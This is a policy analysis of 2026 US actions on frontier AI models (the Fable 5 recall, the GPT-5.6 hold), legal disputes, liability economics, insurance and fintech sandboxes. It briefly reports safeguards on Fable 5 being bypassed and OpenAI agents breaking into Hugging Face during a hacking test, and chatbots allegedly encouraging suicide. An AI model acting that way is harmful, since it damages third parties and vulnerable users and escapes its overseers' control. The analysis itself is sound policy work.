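The next day officials went through it with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Only the companies at the meeting received the details, and some of them were still discussing whether another meeting was needed. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article by 高 (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the most detailed account. It says the Treasury Secretary, the National Cyber Director and Lutnick were leading the work together, with no single agency or person in charge. Shortly before the meeting,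 five Democratic senators had asked the White House what standards it used to evaluate models.

The framework covers closed models only. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported the exemption on 5 August. Yicai's sources understood it as a decision not to ask for tests of open-weight models for now. One reason for such an exemption is that open-weight developers are often smaller. Another is that a rule binding only American developers would leave Chinese models available for download. But a check before release matters more for an open-weight model than for Fable 5, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, while a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

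Secrecy also favours the companies that were invited to the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of groups from the left and right that wanted the White House to publish the document, and noted that open-source developers had mostly been left out. A start-up cannot design a frontier model to meet a test it has never seen. Some of the secrecy may be justified, because an attacker could learn something from a detailed test of hacking skill, but an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can appeal.

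The document was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether a participating developer may also share its model with foreign governments.

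Because of this secrecy, outsiders can learn whether the government reviewed an autumn release, and what it asked for, only if the developer or an official tells them. Hashim and colleagues remarked in early December that the MONITOR Act would formalise what the administration already does, which suggests the practice continued. The Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 cases remain the best evidence of how it works.

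### The recall and the hold compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | Three days after release | Before general release |
| Legal form | Licence requirement under export-control law | Request |
| Time to take effect | Under seven hours | Immediate, since the launch had not happened |
| Delay for the public | 18 full days without Fable 5 | 12 days until the reported clearance |
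| Who went without | All users, then all but the approved organisations for Mythos 5 | Everyone outside about 20 approved companies |
| What changed | A new filter and promises of cooperation | More testing during the preview |
| Reasons given | A general risk, without the evidence | No published standard |
| Review by a court | One lawsuit, dropped before a ruling | No order to challenge |

The two delays were about equally long, but the recall did more damage. Anthropic had already deployed Fable 5 to what it said were hundreds of millions of customers, some of whom had begun to rely on it. OpenAI's customers had never had the new model and were still using earlier ones while they waited.

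Security specialists were among those hurt most by the recall. They had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own systems and lost access for two weeks, while attackers could still use the other models on the market. Dozens of specialists signed a letter asking the government to lift the ban, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026). The think tank CEPA also concluded that a measure meant to prevent cyberattacks had hurt defenders. Foreign defenders fared worse than American ones because only American organisations were on the list of 26 June.

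The loss also changed how allied governments saw their dependence on American models. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the cut-off will encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If they do, a control meant to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries will have moved users towards models that American officials cannot switch off. A short hold on an unreleased model carries less of this risk because no users abroad depend on it yet.

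The recall has one clear advantage over the hold, because it responded to a specific weakness that Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic could study the weakness and train a filter against it. Weeks of testing before release, some of it by the government, had not led to that filter. If the weakness was serious, the case shows that a review before release can miss what other people find soon afterwards, and 30 more days might not have helped. If it was minor, officials were right to allow the release on 9 June and should not have recalled the model on 12 June.

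Outsiders cannot tell whether the 12-day hold on GPT-5.6 achieved anything. OpenAI may have fixed an important problem in that time, or officials may just have needed to get comfortable with the model. Such delays also attract less protest than shutting down a model people already use. The shutdown of Fable 5 led to a lawsuit, an open letter and a list of questions from Congress, because its users knew exactly what they had lost.

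No one has documented a hard-to-reverse harm in either case. On the day of the recall, Anthropic said it knew of no one who had used a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards to do harm. The speed of the shutdown is still encouraging for models that run on their developer's computers. It was fast enough to limit a danger that builds up over weeks, though an attacker can copy a stolen database in one evening.

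### Whether the law allowed it

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The Commerce Department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes the tool as familiar but this letter's breadth as unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national anywhere in the world.

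The legal difficulty is whether using a chatbot counts as an export. Under the export rules, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights probably qualifies, but a Fable 5 customer sends questions over the internet and gets answers back without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has decided that a technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

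The department could answer that a foreign laboratory can obtain much of the technology without the weights by asking a model a huge number of questions and training its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review finds the analogy weak, because the rules exclude finished software from this provision even though engineers can sometimes work out its source code. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, which is an odd basis for cutting off civilians in other countries, such as Portugal.

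Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government and finds its legal basis plausible, since some of a model's answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But he notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to cover it.

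No court has settled the matter. The company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A government that lifts a restriction within three weeks will rarely have to defend it in court. OpenAI's customers had even less basis for a lawsuit, because the government had only made a request, not issued an order.

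The letter also received little review inside the government. Kessler told the House committee that it had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review export licence applications, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement.

### An emergency measure or licensing without law

The case for the government rests on what happened before the letter. According to Rozenshtein's summary of an account by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly used the one tool it had. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to pull Fable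 5 voluntarily. Kessler told Congress that his department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

Anthropic had also spent two months warning the public about the model. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that a company that keeps presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it eventually. An official who heard those warnings and then learned that someone had got past the safeguards could reasonably decide to switch the model off before examining the evidence. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

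Critics reply that the government never showed why Fable 5 was more dangerous than models it left alone. R Street, which favours free markets, argues that export controls based on national security would have applied to every model with the same abilities. It describes the directive as the preclearance regime that the executive order had ruled out ten days earlier, imposed with even less process. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, which made the choice of target look worse.

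Two weeks after restraining Anthropic, officials also held back GPT-5.6, from its main rival, though more gently. This weakens the charge that they were only punishing Anthropic, but strengthens the charge that they had begun to decide which models Americans could use. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote in Hyperdimensional on the day of the GPT-5.6 hold that the result was a de facto involuntary licensing or preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress, an opponent of the administration, made the same argument in August, and Conner, who wrote its article, repeated the phrase in the title of his October piece for Lawfare. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, prefers to call it a system of soft compliance, in which companies cannot really refuse once the White House sees a security risk.

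These two readings are compatible, because officials may have faced a real danger and still lacked a proper legal process for dealing with it. The evidence for a real danger is weak so far, though most of what is public comes from Anthropic. The complaint about process is easier to establish. Lutnick's letter contained no test that Anthropic could meet, the White House has kept its framework secret, and no judge has ruled on either case. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic asked for a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a narrow emergency power along these lines, with written findings, strict time limits and court review.

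The administration's practice is closer to notification with a power to block, so "licensing" is a slightly misleading word for it. A licensing authority normally publishes what an applicant must show, and every applicant needs its consent. No published rule requires US officials to justify an objection. Ball complained in June that nobody knew what a company had to do to satisfy the administration, and that, as far as he could tell, the administration didn't know either.

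## When is it better to check before release, and when to punish afterwards?

In June 2026 the US government stopped one developer's models after release and another's before launch, without a published rule for choosing between the two. Economists have studied that choice for decades, and many of them start from the work of Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a good reason to prevent it, without an official telling it how. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four factors that determine whether this liability is enough or whether the state should impose safety rules in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run.

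### Shavell's four conditions

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works best when the company understands the risk better than officials do. AI developers usually do, because they trained the model, can test it before anyone else, and see how customers use it. National security is an exception, because a developer rarely knows what hostile states are planning or what classified weapons research has found. An authority that examines several developers' models may also recognize a problem in one that it has already seen in another. Sometimes neither the company nor officials know enough, and comparing their knowledge does not help to choose between the two systems. Before Fable 5's release, for example, Anthropic and two governments missed the weakness that Amazon's researchers soon found.

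A developer's limited ability to pay is a reason to check before release. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so any harm beyond that costs it nothing extra. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes "judgment-proof". If a disaster would do harm *h*, the company owns *w*, and victims would win a suit with probability *p*, the company expects to pay *p* times the smaller of *h* and *w*.

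Suppose a model could do $100 billion of damage, its developer has $10 billion in assets, and victims have a 50% chance of winning in court. If the disaster happens, the developer expects to pay $5 billion, or 5% of the harm. Suppose also that a precaution costs $200 million and lowers the chance of the disaster by one percentage point. The precaution is worth $1 billion to society but saves the developer only $50 million, so a developer that cares only about money will skip it.

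The largest developers can easily pay for ordinary injuries, but a company that only just counts as a large developer under the state laws could cause a catastrophe that costs two years of its revenue. The argument for checking before release therefore gets stronger as the developer gets smaller and the possible harm gets larger.

A company may also escape a suit because the harm is thinly spread, appears years later or leaves no trace of its source. If hackers steal a hospital's records, the hospital will rarely learn which AI model they used. If it does, the developer can reply that the hackers committed the crime. Deaths linked to chatbots are easier to trace, since the conversation is often still on the user's phone. This condition therefore favours advance checks for misuse by third parties and lawsuits for harm to a product's own users.

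Liability is generally cheaper to administer than licensing. Courts act only when somebody is hurt and sues, while a licensing agency must examine every product, including the harmless ones. That is a good reason not to license thousands of small AI applications, but it matters much less for frontier models, which only about five American companies develop.

Whether to check AI before release or punish afterwards therefore depends more on the kind of harm than on the technology. A family can sue if it has a chat log as evidence and the defendant can pay damages. The victims of an engineered epidemic probably could not prove where the design came from, and no developer could pay them all.

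Most governments would do better to use both checks before release and liability afterwards, as Shavell showed in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). Regulators in his model cannot see how risky each company is, so they set one standard that is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability adjusts to each company's risk, but it deters less when companies might escape a suit or be unable to pay. A government that uses both can set a lower standard than it would need with regulation alone, because the threat of damages pushes the riskier companies to do more than the minimum. The SAFE AI Act draft combines the two, with government tests before deployment and liability after it.

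### How each rule affects testing before launch

Shavell assumes that companies already know how dangerous their activities are, but the developer of a new AI model has to find out, and the law affects how thoroughly it investigates. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this investigation mathematically.

A product in their model is either good or bad, and at first nobody knows which. The company can pay for tests before launch. The results are public, and each one raises or lowers everyone's estimate of how likely the product is to be good. At any moment the company can give up, keep testing or launch. After launch, ordinary use continues to produce evidence. This evidence is free, but if the product is bad, its use harms the public in the meantime.

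A planner who cared only about society would use three thresholds. To take invented numbers, a planner who began 60% confident in a product might launch it if confidence rose to 90% and abandon it if confidence fell to 20% before launch. After launch, the planner would withdraw the product if confidence dropped to 40%. Launching requires more confidence than staying on the market because, before launch, the planner can gather evidence without exposing anyone to the product.

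In the paper's model, the company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one because customers cannot tell them apart. With no rules, it would launch immediately without testing and never withdraw the product. It also doesn't receive the full value of a good product, because some of that value goes to customers and everyone else. Nearly all of the paper's results depend on how large that share is.

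Suppose a good product is worth $10 million a month to society, of which the company earns $4 million. A bad one also earns the company $4 million but does $24 million of harm to others, for a net loss of $20 million. The table shows what each outcome is worth per month, in millions of dollars.

| | Society | Company, no rules | Company pays for all harm | Company pays for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
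| Good product | +10 | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| Bad product | −20 | +4 | −20 | −8 |

A company that must pay for all the harm bears the whole loss from a bad product but receives only 40% of the gain from a good one. It therefore gives up on promising products too early, launches the others too late and withdraws them too soon. If it pays for half the harm, its gain and its loss are both 40% of society's, and it withdraws products at the right moment. But it still pays the full cost of every test, so it stops testing unpromising products too soon. Information is also worth less to it than to society, so it launches on too little evidence. Henry and colleagues prove that no level of damages corrects all these errors unless the company captures the entire benefit of a good product, in which case full liability does.

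A regulator could instead have the power to withdraw the product once the estimate falls to a fixed threshold, with no damages to pay. The company will then always do some testing, however expensive, because a product launched right at the threshold would come straight off the market. It also persists with testing for longer than it would under damages that led it to withdraw at the same point, because it keeps everything it earns before withdrawal. But when tests are cheap, it launches on less evidence than it would under liability. When tests are expensive, it may launch on more evidence than under liability, because starting further from the threshold lets it expect to sell for longer.

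American AI developers have faced a similar power since the recall of Fable 5. In the theoretical model, the regulator announces the threshold in advance and sticks to it, but the US government has published none. Developers who don't know what evidence would lead to a recall can't tell how much protection more testing would give them.

A regulator with approval powers sets the threshold for launch as well as the one for withdrawal, but it still cannot make the company test. A company that captures most of the benefit will keep testing a product that a planner would have dropped, in the hope of a lucky run of results. The regulator should therefore set both thresholds higher than the planner would. A company that captures little of the benefit gives up too soon, so the regulator should set lower thresholds to encourage it to keep testing.

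When the outside benefit is moderate, it is best to combine approval and liability, because together they can reach the planner's result and neither can alone. The regulator sets the thresholds where the planner would, and the threat of damages stops the company from continuing with a bad product. Once the outside benefit passes a critical size, damages only discourage testing that society needs, so the best policy is lenient approval, with the power to withdraw and no liability.

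That last result supports preemption, the American legal term for official approval shielding a company from lawsuits. The US Supreme Court accepted preemption for medical devices in 2008 and rejected it for drugs a year later. Any federal approval system for AI would raise the same dispute.

### Does the model fit frontier AI?

Taken literally, the paper might support exempting AI developers from liability. Strong competition reduces a company's share of the benefit, and frontier developers have only a few months before rivals catch up. If most of the value of a good model goes to its users, the theory implies that approval should be lenient and developers should pay no damages.

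Several of the paper's assumptions fit frontier AI badly, however. It assumes that the company can always pay for the harm it causes, and that withdrawal costs nothing. It also assumes that harm builds up month by month, so withdrawal limits it. The paper acknowledges that when harm comes in a single event, liability gives the company no reason to withdraw afterwards. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies cases in which the regulator learns the truth only after an activity starts and undoing it is costly. Merged companies are hard to separate, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. Finally, the first paper assumes that test results are public, while AI developers hold most of the evidence about their own models.

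US aircraft regulation shows the risk of relying on liability to get a product withdrawn. Henry and colleagues describe the certification system as lenient approval backed by heavy liability. One manufacturer approved about 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and Boeing's 737 MAX was certified 394 days after its first flight. Boeing faced large claims after the crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia, but according to Henry and colleagues, neither Boeing nor the airlines withdrew the plane voluntarily, and the US government grounded it.

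The paper's most useful lesson for AI is probably that full liability can discourage a developer from investigating a promising model, while an approval requirement can lead a company to keep testing a bad one until it passes. But the paper's result against liability is a poor guide to policy. A broad exemption from liability would do little to encourage testing for catastrophes the developer could never pay for, and it would prevent people with ordinary injuries from claiming compensation the developer can pay.

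### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI is the clearest test so far of what happens when an AI company faces many injury claims and runs out of money. Its chatbots play fictional characters and celebrities. In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, and other families later sued too. The company agreed to settle five of the cases early in 2026, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

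The suits seem to have made the product safer, though too late for the children who had died. After the families sued, the company added messages that direct users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots. Senators and state officials were pressing the company at the same time, so the suits may not be the only reason for the changes.

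Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, but its finances were so weak that it could have failed without any lawsuits. The company told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports figures that the outlet 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

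The bankruptcy still matters for anyone with an unsettled claim. The company reported assets of $50 million to $100 million, and Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put its debts above $50 million. The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer could then run the chatbots without taking on the old lawsuits, and the people suing would compete with other creditors for whatever was left.

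In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.ai's platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won a licence and some other assets for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sales still needed court approval. Private lawsuits and state investigations were open at the time, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

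A company's ability to pay can also change quickly. Character.AI was valued at more than $1 billion in 2023. In September 2024 its founders and dozens of employees left for Google as part of a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Garcia sued weeks later and named Google and the founders as defendants too, so she did not depend on the start-up's money alone. Victims of a company without a rich partner would not have that backup.

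### The state suits against OpenAI

States can sue when individual victims don't, which partly fixes the weakness Shavell identified. Kentucky's Attorney General sued Character.AI, alleging that the service encouraged suicide and self-injury and exposed minors to sexual content. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

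OpenAI is much better able to pay for such harms than Character.AI was, but delay is the bigger problem. The states sued more than three years after ChatGPT's release, and a final judgment could take years more, by which time the versions that caused the harm will be long out of use. A judgment might still make every developer more careful with its next model.

An advantage of punishing afterwards is that liability can cover harm that nobody thought to write a rule about. California's suit against OpenAI is an example. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skill, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI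 without safeguards*). A rule that required permission only for public release would not have covered the attack, because it happened during a test.

### Insurance as a repair

The main proposal for developers who cannot pay damages is to make them buy liability insurance, so that victims have a fund to claim from. Insurance might also make developers more careful, but this is far less certain because a company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

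In the earlier example, a developer with $10 billion refused to spend $200 million on a precaution against a $100 billion disaster. Suppose the developer had to buy $50 billion of insurance. If victims had an even chance of winning their claims, the precaution would save the insurer $250 million in expected payouts. The insurer would gain by refusing to insure the developer without the precaution, or by charging much less if the developer took it.

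In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers reduce harm. They can inspect a company, charge it according to its risk, make it bear part of each loss and pay for safety research. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard, and often they don't. Insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, and some have encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) use cyber insurance as a cautionary example in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*.

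Trout thinks a narrow insurance mandate could work for frontier AI, covering a few major developers and only the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. He would like a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. With no rivals, it would have no reason to underprice risks to win business. He would also bar developers from relying on insurers they own, since the risk would stay with the developer. He favours liability without proof of fault, or rules that make one party responsible for all the damage, so that victims have less to prove. Trout has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer.

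Pricing the insurance is the hardest part. The insurer in the example knew that the precaution cut the risk by one percentage point, but nobody has such a figure for a real frontier model. Insurers can price car accidents because there are millions of them, but an AI catastrophe on the scale Trout has in mind has no claims history. An insurer would have to rely on the same tests and expert judgment as a government regulator. It would also have no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy limit, and no insurer could cover the worst cases.

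Trout's insurance mandate would not have helped the families suing Character.AI. He finds that insurance does less to prevent small risks and accidents involving a product's own customers, where market pressure already gives companies some reason to take care. The families needed guaranteed payment more than they needed an insurer acting as a private regulator, and requiring the company to carry ordinary liability insurance could have provided that guarantee.

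If the law forbids a developer to release a model without insurance, the developer in effect needs the insurer's permission. The insurer would have one advantage over an official in this role, because it would lose a premium whenever it refused a safe model. If there were only one insurer, a developer it turned down would have nowhere else to apply and would need some way to appeal.

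## What did a decade of fintech sandboxes achieve?

A regulatory sandbox adds a trial on real customers between the two stages that Henry and colleagues modelled, testing before launch and full release. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one in 2016 for fintech, meaning new financial services built on software. Other governments quickly copied it, and by 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

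Researchers know a fair amount about the companies that took part in fintech sandboxes but much less about their customers, who matter more to anyone deciding how to release a risky product.

### From application to exit

British companies generally need the FCA's authorisation before they sell regulated financial services, so the ordinary rules are already permission-first. The sandbox lets selected firms start on easier terms. An applicant describes its product, the benefit to customers and its test plan. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff take two to three weeks to decide whether the application deserves a full assessment, and a panel of senior officials then takes 8 to 12 weeks. Firms that fail the first check get no detailed feedback and cannot appeal.

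A firm accepted into the sandbox gets a case officer, who helps it prepare the test and its safeguards. If the product needs authorisation, the firm must also apply for a restricted version that covers only the agreed test. An earlier version of the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* allowed 6 to 12 months for authorisation. If that still holds, a start-up could wait from eight months to well over a year before it serves its first test customer. The test usually lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to report the results to the FCA, and if the test succeeded, it can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

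The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* explains that firms in the sandbox are still regulated. Officials can explain how they would apply a rule to the test, waive or modify one of the FCA's own rules, or promise in a letter not to discipline the firm over the test. They cannot waive national or international law, and the letter does not reduce the firm's liability to customers it harms. A firm in the sandbox therefore needs permission before release, tests under looser rules and remains liable afterwards. This is selective permission, neither purely permission-first nor purely permissionless, and a competitor that the FCA turns down has to follow the ordinary rules.

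The FCA turns down most applicants. It accepted 24 of 69 in the first round in July 2016, and 168 of 578 by the end of 2022, according to the FCA's *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026). In the year to March 2026, applications rose to 142, and the FCA accepted 14. The FCA's *Theme 4* says the two most common reasons for refusal were that the applicant did not need the sandbox's support and that its product was not really new.

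### Did taking part help the firms?

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, made the first serious attempt to find out what sandboxes achieved. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses data on the capital that UK fintech firms raised between 2014 and 2019. The FCA admitted firms in rounds, so at any date some had entered the sandbox, some would enter later and many never would. Comparing these groups helps separate the effect of entry from that of a general boom in fintech funding.

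After entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital on average and became 50% more likely to raise any. They also survived more often and obtained more patents. Smaller and younger firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign and first-time investors. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. Cornelli and colleagues infer that the sandbox reassures investors who know little about a firm and lowers the cost of working out the rules for inexperienced founders. Investors may also treat admission as an endorsement. In that case the sandbox would steer money towards the firms the FCA accepts, perhaps away from those it rejects, without improving anyone's product.

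Hellmann and colleagues reached a less favourable result. They started with the 111 firms that entered in the first five rounds and dropped those that were more than seven years old or lacked data from before and after entry. They then matched each remaining firm with a randomly chosen start-up founded in the same year in the same narrow industry. This left 46 pairs with company accounts and 38 pairs with fundraising data.

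Their statistical model compares sandbox firms with their matched partners, which indicates whether the sandbox attracts or selects stronger companies. It also compares sandbox firms before and after entry, which indicates whether taking part changes them. The table shows simple averages from their data.

| | Matched firms | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
|---|---|---|---|
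| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |
| Liabilities | £0.9 million | £3.0 million | £3.5 million |
| Quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Capital raised per quarter | £722,000 | £402,000 | £325,000 |

Sandbox firms had about twice as many employees as the matched firms and raised capital more often. The matched firms raised more on average, but the amounts vary so widely that this difference could easily be chance. Sandbox firms did not grow or raise money significantly more after entry than before. Hellmann and colleagues conclude that the sandbox screens firms more than it speeds up their growth.

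### Why the two studies disagree

Hellmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to differences between the two studies' statistical models. Cornelli and colleagues let the effect of entering the sandbox vary with a firm's characteristics, while Hellmann and colleagues estimated one average effect for all firms and adjusted for each firm's age. If the sandbox mainly helps the smallest firms, a single average could hide some of the benefit to them.

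The small sample probably also helps explain the gap in amounts raised. With only 38 sandbox firms and a few enormous funding rounds, a 15% increase would be very hard to detect. Sample size is a weaker explanation for the gap in the chance of raising any money. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that this chance fell by 1.4 percentage points after entry, and their figures imply a margin of error of about seven points either way. A 50% rise from the 19.6% in the table would be almost ten points, well outside that range. The timing of entry doesn't explain the gap either, because they also found no significant change when they compared firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered later.

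A third explanation is that the sandbox may also have helped the matched firms, which came from the same industries as the participants. If so, the comparison understates how useful the sandbox was to participants. The same paper found that after a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups appeared in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised capital after a year. One reason may be that rivals can copy a solution the FCA has accepted. For example, the first regulated equity crowdfunding platform, which let the public buy shares in young companies, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the same treatment.

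Hellmann and colleagues call the evidence for these spillovers strong, but it seems weaker than that. The effect was statistically significant in only a few of the quarters they examined, and a promising industry might independently attract both sandbox applicants and other start-ups.

Neither team could assign firms to the sandbox at random, so a firm that applied just as it was about to grow quickly would make the sandbox look more effective than it is. The sandbox probably selects firms that investors would have liked anyway. It may also help small, unfamiliar firms raise money, though how much it helps is uncertain.

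### What happened to the customers?

Neither team measured harm to customers, effects on financial stability or the quality of the rules that regulators wrote afterwards. This is the main objection to the evidence from Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University. In *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), she argues that figures on funding and patents don't show whether the innovation benefits anyone except the innovators. A lender that overcharges people who don't understand their contracts could raise plenty of capital, survive for years and file a patent. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage Allen quotes, that their results don't necessarily make sandboxes good for society overall, since raising capital is only one aim alongside consumer welfare and financial stability.

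Survival is also an awkward measure of success. GEN's *FCA Regulatory sandbox*, a summary by a network that promotes entrepreneurship, cites a 2021 count in which 24 of 108 sandbox firms had gone out of business. That figure is hard to interpret without the failure rate of similar firms. A failure can also be a good result for the regulator, if the trial exposed a bad product before many people bought it.

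The trials are too small to reveal rare harms. If a product ruins one customer in 10,000, a test with 1,000 customers has only about a 10% chance of producing even one case. Six months is also short for a pension product or a long loan, whose faults may take years to appear. A few hundred test accounts cannot show what would happen if an app's millions of users all tried to withdraw their money on the same day.

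Limiting the number of customers protects the public during a sandbox test, because a bad product can hurt only the people taking part. This would work equally well for an AI system that screens loan applications, but it would offer little protection against a model that a single user could turn into a weapon.

### Canada's crypto platforms

The most detailed account of customer protection in a sandbox comes from Canada, where securities regulators used one to supervise online crypto trading platforms. These platforms often hold their customers' money and crypto, so a dishonest or careless manager can lose all of it. The collapses of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX in 2019 and of FTX in 2022 showed this risk.

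Sarro (2025), in *Sandbox Fictions*, found that the regulators had reduced this danger, which he considers the most serious. They were slower to address dangers they did not already know from ordinary securities trading, even though a supervised trial is supposed to reveal such problems early. In those cases they tended to wait until customers had suffered enough harm to draw public attention to the regulators' inaction.

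The platforms were also supposed to move to ordinary rules when their trials ended. When Sarro wrote in early 2025, 19 of them had left the sandbox in name but still operated under individual waivers. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. During 2023 and 2024, regulators also tolerated trading in stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a steady value, despite public statements suggesting the waivers did not allow it. A new competitor could not have known from the published terms which ones regulators would enforce.

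Sarro asks when the law should make regulators replace such waivers with general rules. A fixed expiry date is one answer, though regulators could be tempted to extend it for firms with many customers. He also points out that the platforms had a reason to join only because broad prohibitions already covered what they did. This limits what a sandbox can offer in a permissionless regime.

### What the regulators learned

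Supporters often cite a Malaysian trial as an example of a sandbox improving the rules. Malaysian law required companies to check new customers' identities in person, which made it hard for people in rural areas to open accounts online. WorldRemit, a British money transfer company, tested remote checks under the central bank's supervision. The bank was satisfied with the results and changed its rules to let remittance companies, including WorldRemit's competitors, verify customers with a selfie and other remote evidence.

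The story comes from *Early Lessons on Regulatory Innovations to Enable Inclusive FinTech* (2019), a joint report by the UNSGSA FinTech Working Group, a United Nations group, and CCAF, a Cambridge research centre. The report draws on interviews with more than 40 regulators and other experts. Despite the success in that story, its main conclusion is that sandboxes are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion, meaning access to financial services for people without bank accounts. Regulators could settle most of the questions that came up in sandbox tests without a live trial. Often an innovation office, which advises firms on the rules but does not relax them, would be enough, and it can start with two or three staff.

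Sandboxes require far more resources, because officials have to work closely with each firm. In the same report, which Allen cites, almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed said they had significantly underestimated the resources they would need. Allen suspects that most of the benefit comes from the guidance, which regulators could offer without weakening any protections. The studies of British firms can't separate the effect of guidance from that of relaxed rules, because sandbox firms received both together.

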